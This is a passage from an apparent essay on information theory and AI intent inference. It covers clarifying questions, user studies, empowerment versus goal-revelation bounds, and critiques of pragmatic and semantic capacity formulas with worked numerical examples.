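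The value of information of a question is the expected improvement in the result once the system has the answer. A question is worth asking if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that estimates this value by simulating possible answers. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as this system, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

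In a test of preparing meals for people with hidden preferences, the new system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent, despite asking about five times as many questions. Even a system that always asked did about 6 points worse than the new system. When simulated users could correct an answer after seeing it, the new system asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. None of the other methods adapted like this. Making models reason for longer didn't solve the problem, since they asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

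Asking can also make the result worse. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, the clarifying model asked 4.2 times per task before training, and the agent succeeded slightly less often than with no questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 times per task. Timing matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can either search for a missing detail or ask the user. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed and takes time the agent could spend on other parts of the job. Having other work can therefore be a reason to ask immediately.

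### What happens with real users

Having an AI system respond first and relying on users to correct it works only if they notice mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For each decision, all participants sent the same prewritten request, and half then answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing to install the lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

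Participants who answered questions felt the system understood them better and were more satisfied. But they read each response for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39 percent.

These figures don't prove that questions make people careless, because participants who answered questions had less reason to ask for changes. Their options matched their answers, while the others received options at random. Those who answered questions also identified the planted mistake less often, in 30 percent of cases compared with 38 percent, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger within this group, which identified 23 percent of the mistakes in parts of the decision it had answered a question about, compared with 37 percent elsewhere. Answering a question about installation, for example,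 may have convinced participants that the system had the installation right.

Some questions fail because users don't know the answer yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which. This person realizes they want something restrained but personal only after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

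Kim and colleagues represent such wishes as a tree. A simulated user may start by wanting a poem about an animal, discover from a draft about a dog that it should be a pet, and only then be able to discover that it should be a cat. When they instructed a Llama model to help users discover what they wanted, it mainly asked questions, and the share of wishes it uncovered in drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. A Qwen model with the same instruction offered concrete options instead, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent. Training raised that share to 45.2 percent. The simulated users can't state a wish they haven't discovered, so the design partly explains the poor results for questions.

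The paper also includes a study of 75 people who wrote a story, a poem or an essay. Of those who used a trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the one with only the instruction. If the groups were the same size, the difference between 84 and 80 percent is one person.

### Revealing an intent or forming one

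The formula for expected information gain assumes that the intent stays the same while the system asks about it. But a question such as "Should the report open with the annual total?" can give an undecided worker a preference, just as a draft can. The system would count the answer as up to 1 bit of information about the worker's intent, even though the worker had no preference before it asked.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned existing benchmarks into conversations in which the user reveals, revises or redirects the request over several turns. Models from several families did substantially worse in these conversations than when they received the full request at once. The researchers controlled the changes, so the results measure how well models follow them, but not how often real users change their minds.

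In the study by Kim and colleagues, only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of a preference. This doesn't show that people started with a fully formed intent, because people who form an intent gradually may add details without contradicting themselves.

There is more direct evidence that people's criteria change when they see outputs. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) graded a language model's outputs against criteria they had set. Several added criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and some relaxed existing ones. For example, two who had wanted every item in a list to be a proper noun decided that most would do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that such changes fit only the outputs people happened to see.

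To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask people for their criteria, show each person one of two drafts at random, and then let everyone compare both and choose one. If a draft only reveals an existing intent, the final choice shouldn't depend on which draft a person saw first. Suppose 70 percent of people who first saw a report with regional tables choose that version, but only 30 percent of people who first saw the report without tables choose the version with them. If the groups are the same size, the first draft and the final choice share 0.12 bits of mutual information, and the draft must have influenced what some people chose.

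A third group that saw no draft until the final comparison would show how much criteria change with time and reflection alone. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) took a similar precaution. People rated research ideas on two occasions, with some ideas repeated, so the researchers could tell a change in standards from a change in the quality of the ideas.

Even when people change their minds about a response, their underlying intent may be the same. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated their conversations with language models, then rated 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings because they had tried the advice, such as a recipe. Someone who lowered their rating of a recipe may have wanted a good dinner all along and learned only that this recipe didn't produce one.

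## Whether bits measure what the user cares about

Suppose a user is equally likely to want any of 1,024 things, so the intent has an entropy of 10 bits. One interface tells the system which of 32 groups the intent belongs to, with 32 intents in each group. Another tells the system exactly what the user wants half the time, and sends nothing otherwise. Both convey 5 bits:

$$\log_2 1024-\log_2 32=5,\qquad \tfrac12\log_2 1024+\tfrac12\cdot 0=5.$$

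With the first interface, the system has to choose among 32 equally likely intents and is right 3.1 percent of the time. With the second, it is right whenever the signal arrives and very occasionally guesses correctly when it doesn't, so it is right 50.05 percent of the time overall. As we saw, a garbled but specific request can do better still with the same 5 bits. An interface can also convey more information and give a worse result. If the first interface had 64 groups of 16, it would convey 6 bits, but the system would be right only 6.25 percent of the time.

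Which interface is better also depends on what the user would accept. If each group consisted of 32 versions of one report, and the user would accept any of them, the first interface would always succeed and the second would succeed about 52 percent of the time.

Whatever the user cares about, an ideal reader can't do worse with a signal that contains everything in another signal plus something more, because the reader can ignore the addition. Zhang and colleagues found that real models don't always ignore it.

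### What success implies about information

Researchers who study how much control people keep over AI systems have encountered the same problem. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) consider a person who has one of $N$ goals and acts alongside a robot that doesn't know which. Their combined actions determine what happens over a limited number of steps.

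The paper compares three quantities. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the resulting events, so it measures how much the person could influence events, regardless of their goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the events. Individual power, which Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed earlier in 2026, depends on how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. For example, four goals that the person would certainly reach give 2 bits, and four that they would reach half the time give 1 bit.

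The main theorem puts the three in order:

$$B\ \le\ I(\text{goal};\text{events})\ \le\ \text{empowerment},$$

where $B$ is a lower bound calculated from individual power. For the second inequality, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, as Bai did, because the person can react to events as they unfold.

The lower bound comes from an observer who sees which goal the events satisfied and guesses that the person was pursuing it. If the person reaches every goal with probability $c$, the observer is right at least that often. A sharper form of Fano's inequality then gives

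$$I(\text{goal};\text{events})\ \ge\ \log_2 N-h(c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $c$. With 1,024 goals and a success rate of 90 percent, the events must carry at least 8.5 of the 10 bits.

A high success rate therefore implies a lot of information only if the goals are equally likely and no outcome satisfies two of them. When one intent is much more common than the rest, as with the reports for the board, a good default can succeed without any information. An outcome that satisfies several goals can too. If the office system answered every request with a file containing all eight reports, every worker would get the right one, although the response would contain no information about what they wanted.

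A second theorem covers overlapping goals. Let $P$ be the share of interactions in which people reach the goal they are pursuing, and let $K$ be the average number of goals that an outcome satisfies. Then

$$I(\text{goal};\text{events})\ \ge\ P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

For the file with all eight reports, $P$ and $K/N$ are both 1, so the bound is zero. If a system delivers a single report and it is the right one 60 percent of the time, the bound is 0.91 bits. If the report is always wrong, the bound is 0.19 bits, because an observer can at least rule out the report that arrived.

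Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest calculating this bound from records of a deployed system, to monitor how much power its users keep. They advise against training the system to increase it, since that would corrupt the measurement. But the calculation requires a record of what each user wanted and whether they got it. Anyone with that record already knows the success rate, $P$. The bound corrects $P$ for chance, but $P$ is closer to what users care about.

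### Information without success

High mutual information does not guarantee a high success rate. The systems described earlier that swap two labels or always deliver the next report on the list lose no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the person pursues each goal as before, but someone has rewired the interface so that each attempt produces what an attempt at a different goal would have produced. The mutual information stays the same because the outcomes are still as easy to tell apart. If no goal keeps its own outcome, and attempts never reached the wrong goal before the rewiring, the success rate falls to zero.

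In their example, a person has one of two equally likely goals, and each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure. The events carry 0.9 bits about the goal. If the two successful outcomes are swapped, so that each goal leads to the outcome meant for the other, the events still carry 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. So no formula that uses only mutual information can guarantee any level of success.

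A person who noticed the swap could undo it by asking for the opposite of what they wanted. The result applies to a user who keeps their old habits, or to a decoder with fixed rules. Learning the new arrangement takes one attempt with two buttons, but a user with 1,024 scrambled requests would have to learn it piece by piece.

Empowerment can be even more misleading, because it also counts influence over things the person doesn't care about. In another of the paper's examples, a person has four goals and three steps. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, so the empowerment over three steps is 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which makes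 13 possible courses of events and an empowerment of $\log_2 13$, or 3.7 bits.

Several research groups have proposed assistants that maximize a person's empowerment, or some substitute for it, partly because the assistant then doesn't have to work out what the person wants. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment without knowing what the person wants would choose the switches, even though they leave the person unable to reach any goal. Similarly, a writing system could let an office worker adjust every font, margin and color but always write about the fourth quarter.

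Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested less contrived cases by simulating 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations to choose from. Every situation offered eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. The situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 58 percent of environments. The situation with the highest goal revelation also had the highest value of $B$ in 42 percent. The paper compares this agreement to a coin flip, which understates it, since a random choice among 50 situations would agree only 2 percent of the time. But the simulation excluded both problems, because it contained no irrelevant outcomes and no scrambled goals.

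### A wrong dose and a wrong font

Even an accurate system may have to choose which details to get right, and the number of bits in a detail doesn't measure how much it matters. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system for a medicine label without specifying the dose or font. The dose is equally likely to be 5 or 50 milligrams, and the preferred font is equally likely to be any of four. Learning the dose would provide 1 bit of information, and learning the font would provide 2. A system that asks the question with the highest expected information gain will therefore ask about the font.

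An error measure corrects this by weighting each mistake by how much it matters. If a wrong font counts as 1 point of error and a wrong dose as 1,000, guessing the font gives an average error of 0.75 points and guessing the dose gives 500. The rate-distortion function for this measure describes the best use of a limited number of bits. If only one bit can get through, it should identify the dose.

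The value of information, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system estimated before asking a question, applies the same correction to a decision. If $U(x,a)$ is how good action $a$ is for a user with intent $x$, the value of a signal $y$ is

$$\mathbb E_y\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb E\big[U(x,a)\mid y\big]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb E\big[U(x,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average result if the system chooses its action after receiving the signal. The second is the best it can do without the signal. In the pharmacy, an answer about the dose is worth 500 points, and an answer about the font is worth 0.75.

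The value of asking also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the system can leave the dose blank, and the time the pharmacist spends filling it in counts as a loss of 20 points. Leaving it blank is then the best choice without an answer, so the value of asking falls from 500 points to 20, even though the answer still conveys 1 bit.

Some information has no value. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the office worker's report is for the board, and the system asks whether it is due this week. A yes raises the chance to 95 percent, and a no lowers it to 60 percent. If all mistakes are equally bad, the system should write for the board in either case, so the answer can't improve the report even though it carries information about the audience.

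But someone has to supply the points, and they depend on what the user wants. A designer who needs a label for a film prop could send the same prompt as the pharmacist. The designer may not care about the dose, because the bottle will be empty, but may care a great deal about the font, because it will appear on screen.

We can treat the penalty for each error as part of the user's hidden intent and assign probabilities to the possible penalties. Suppose 99 percent of label requests come from pharmacists and 1 percent from film designers, who lose 100 points if the font is wrong and none if the dose is wrong. Knowing the dose is worth 495 points on average, and knowing the font about 1.5. The system should still ask about the dose first, and the same is true for a wide range of similar figures, so a rough idea of what matters is often enough to choose a question. But the calculation required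 us to put a pharmacist's error and a designer's error on the same scale, and we could not work out how to do that by measuring how much their prompts convey.

### Building purpose into the theory

Some researchers have tried to extend information theory to what Weaver called the semantic and effectiveness problems. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) is an ambitious recent attempt, and its first example is a person using a language model. Niu and Zhang group signals with the same meaning into one class, then group meanings that call for the same action into a larger class. Pragmatic entropy is the uncertainty about which action is best, so distinctions that wouldn't change the action don't add to it.

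Niu and Zhang give the example of a self-driving car that sees a green light with probability 0.6, yellow with 0.3 and red with 0.1. The entropy of the color is 1.295 bits. They group green and yellow as "proceed with caution", for which the best action is to go, and leave red as "stop". The uncertainty about the action is then only 0.469 bits.

The result depends entirely on this grouping, and the grouping conflicts with the values that the paper assigns to the two actions:

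| Light | Value of going | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | −5 |
| Yellow | −2 | 1 |
| Red | −100 | 5 |

The theory requires all signals in a class to have the same best action. Stopping is better at a yellow light, so yellow belongs with red. With that grouping, the uncertainty about the action is 0.971 bits. The published grouping reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, but it makes the car drive through yellow lights, which lowers the average value from 6.8 to 5.9. Someone who saw only the entropies would prefer the worse grouping.

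Their definition of capacity has a more serious problem. With $X$ for the input of the channel and $Y$ for its output, it is

$$C_p=\max_{p(x)}\,\max_{g}\,\big[H(X)+H(Y)-H_p(X,Y)\big],$$

where $g$ is the way of grouping pairs of inputs and outputs and $H_p$ is the entropy of the groups. The last term is zero if all pairs go into a single group. Consider a line that carries one binary digit at a time and is so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input. Its Shannon capacity is zero, but this formula gives 2 bits.

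The formula gives its highest value when one action is always best, even though there is then nothing to communicate. Niu and Zhang could reply that nobody is free to merge everything because the task determines the grouping, but in this case the task itself merges everything. They explain that their capacity can exceed Shannon's because a system that only has to get the action right can tolerate more errors. That tolerance may mean a task needs fewer bits, which the rate-distortion function already accounts for, but it doesn't let a line convey more information about which action is best. By the data-processing inequality, that information can't exceed Shannon's capacity.

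The same thing happens in their formula for a channel with random noise of the kind that the Shannon–Hartley theorem covers:

$$C_p=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(\Omega^4\big(1+\tfrac{P}{\sigma^2}\big)\Big)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\Big)+2\log_2\Omega.$$

Here $P$ is the signal power, $\sigma^2$ is the noise power and $\Omega$ is the average size of a class of signals that serve the same purpose. Doubling $\Omega$ adds 2 bits, however noisy the channel is. If $\Omega$ is 2, the capacity is 2 bits even when the sender transmits nothing.

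The paper's definition of the value of information is sounder, since it follows the standard one with signals grouped by action. But one of its numerical examples is wrong. It merges traffic lights that call for the same action and reports a value of about 0.5 for the merged signal and 4.2 for the full one. Both signals support the same decisions, so their values are equal under the paper's own probabilities.

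Applying the theory to a prompt requires a list of possible actions, a rule for which texts mean the same thing, and a score for every action under every intent. Niu and Zhang assume these are available. They acknowledge that people's aims may be implicit, changing or contradictory, and leave these cases to future work. But anyone who had the scores and the probability of each intent could calculate a prompt's value directly, without a pragmatic version of entropy.

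### What counts as the same meaning

Other papers disagree about whether semantic capacity can exceed Shannon capacity. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) says it can't if the physical channel is fixed. *Semantic Communication* (2025) arrives at a rate that exceeds Shannon capacity by $H(X\mid S)$, the uncertainty about the signal that remains once the meaning is known. If every meaning has four equally likely wordings, the excess is 2 bits. Those bits identify the wording, which a receiver who wants only the meaning doesn't need. The survey *Semantic Communications* (2024) concludes that semantic capacity has no generally accepted definition.

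*Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu, 2026) is more cautious and keeps Shannon's formula for mutual information. It defines semantic capacity as the most information that can pass from the sender's statements to the receiver's when the encoder and decoder may use only permitted translations between statements and signals. Because Shannon's theory has no such restriction, semantic capacity is never higher than Shannon's capacity. *Semantic Rate-Distortion Theory* (2026) says that the new parts of this framework are the permitted translations and the standard for a good reconstruction.

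Xu's standard is that the receiver must be able to draw the same conclusions as the sender. The main example is a small database about routes between four places. Four of its eight facts describe direct links, and the other four describe paths. The path facts follow from the links by two rules: a link is a path, and a link followed by a path is a path. Identifying one of the eight facts takes 3 bits, but Xu's standard requires only 2, enough to identify one of the four links.

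The saving is smaller than it sounds because two bits identify only one of the four links. The calculation measures what happens when one fact in the database changes and the other seven stay the same. If the sender selects a path fact, Xu's code transmits an arbitrary link instead. This counts as a perfect result because the missing path still follows from the rest of the database, but it would be a poor result for someone who had asked for that path.

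Xu also considers a receiver whose database lacks one of the sender's links and contains one that the sender doesn't have. Only three sevenths of the conclusions that either database supports are supported by both, and a better line can't change this. Yet Xu gives this receiver the same semantic capacity, 2.536 bits, as one whose database supports exactly the sender's conclusions. But that figure is the capacity of the noisy ten-symbol line, and with only eight facts to send, the maximum is about 2.32 bits. This maximum is also the same for both receivers, so the capacity doesn't show whether a receiver can reach the right conclusions. Xu uses a separate measure for that.

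Xu's theory requires a formal language, rules of inference and a list of permitted translations, all of which a database designer can provide. It also assumes that two sets of statements are equally good if they have the same consequences, and a user may disagree. For example, an annual sales total follows from the four quarterly figures, so by Xu's standard a report can omit it without losing anything, but a board with ten minutes to read the report may want that total more than anything else in it.
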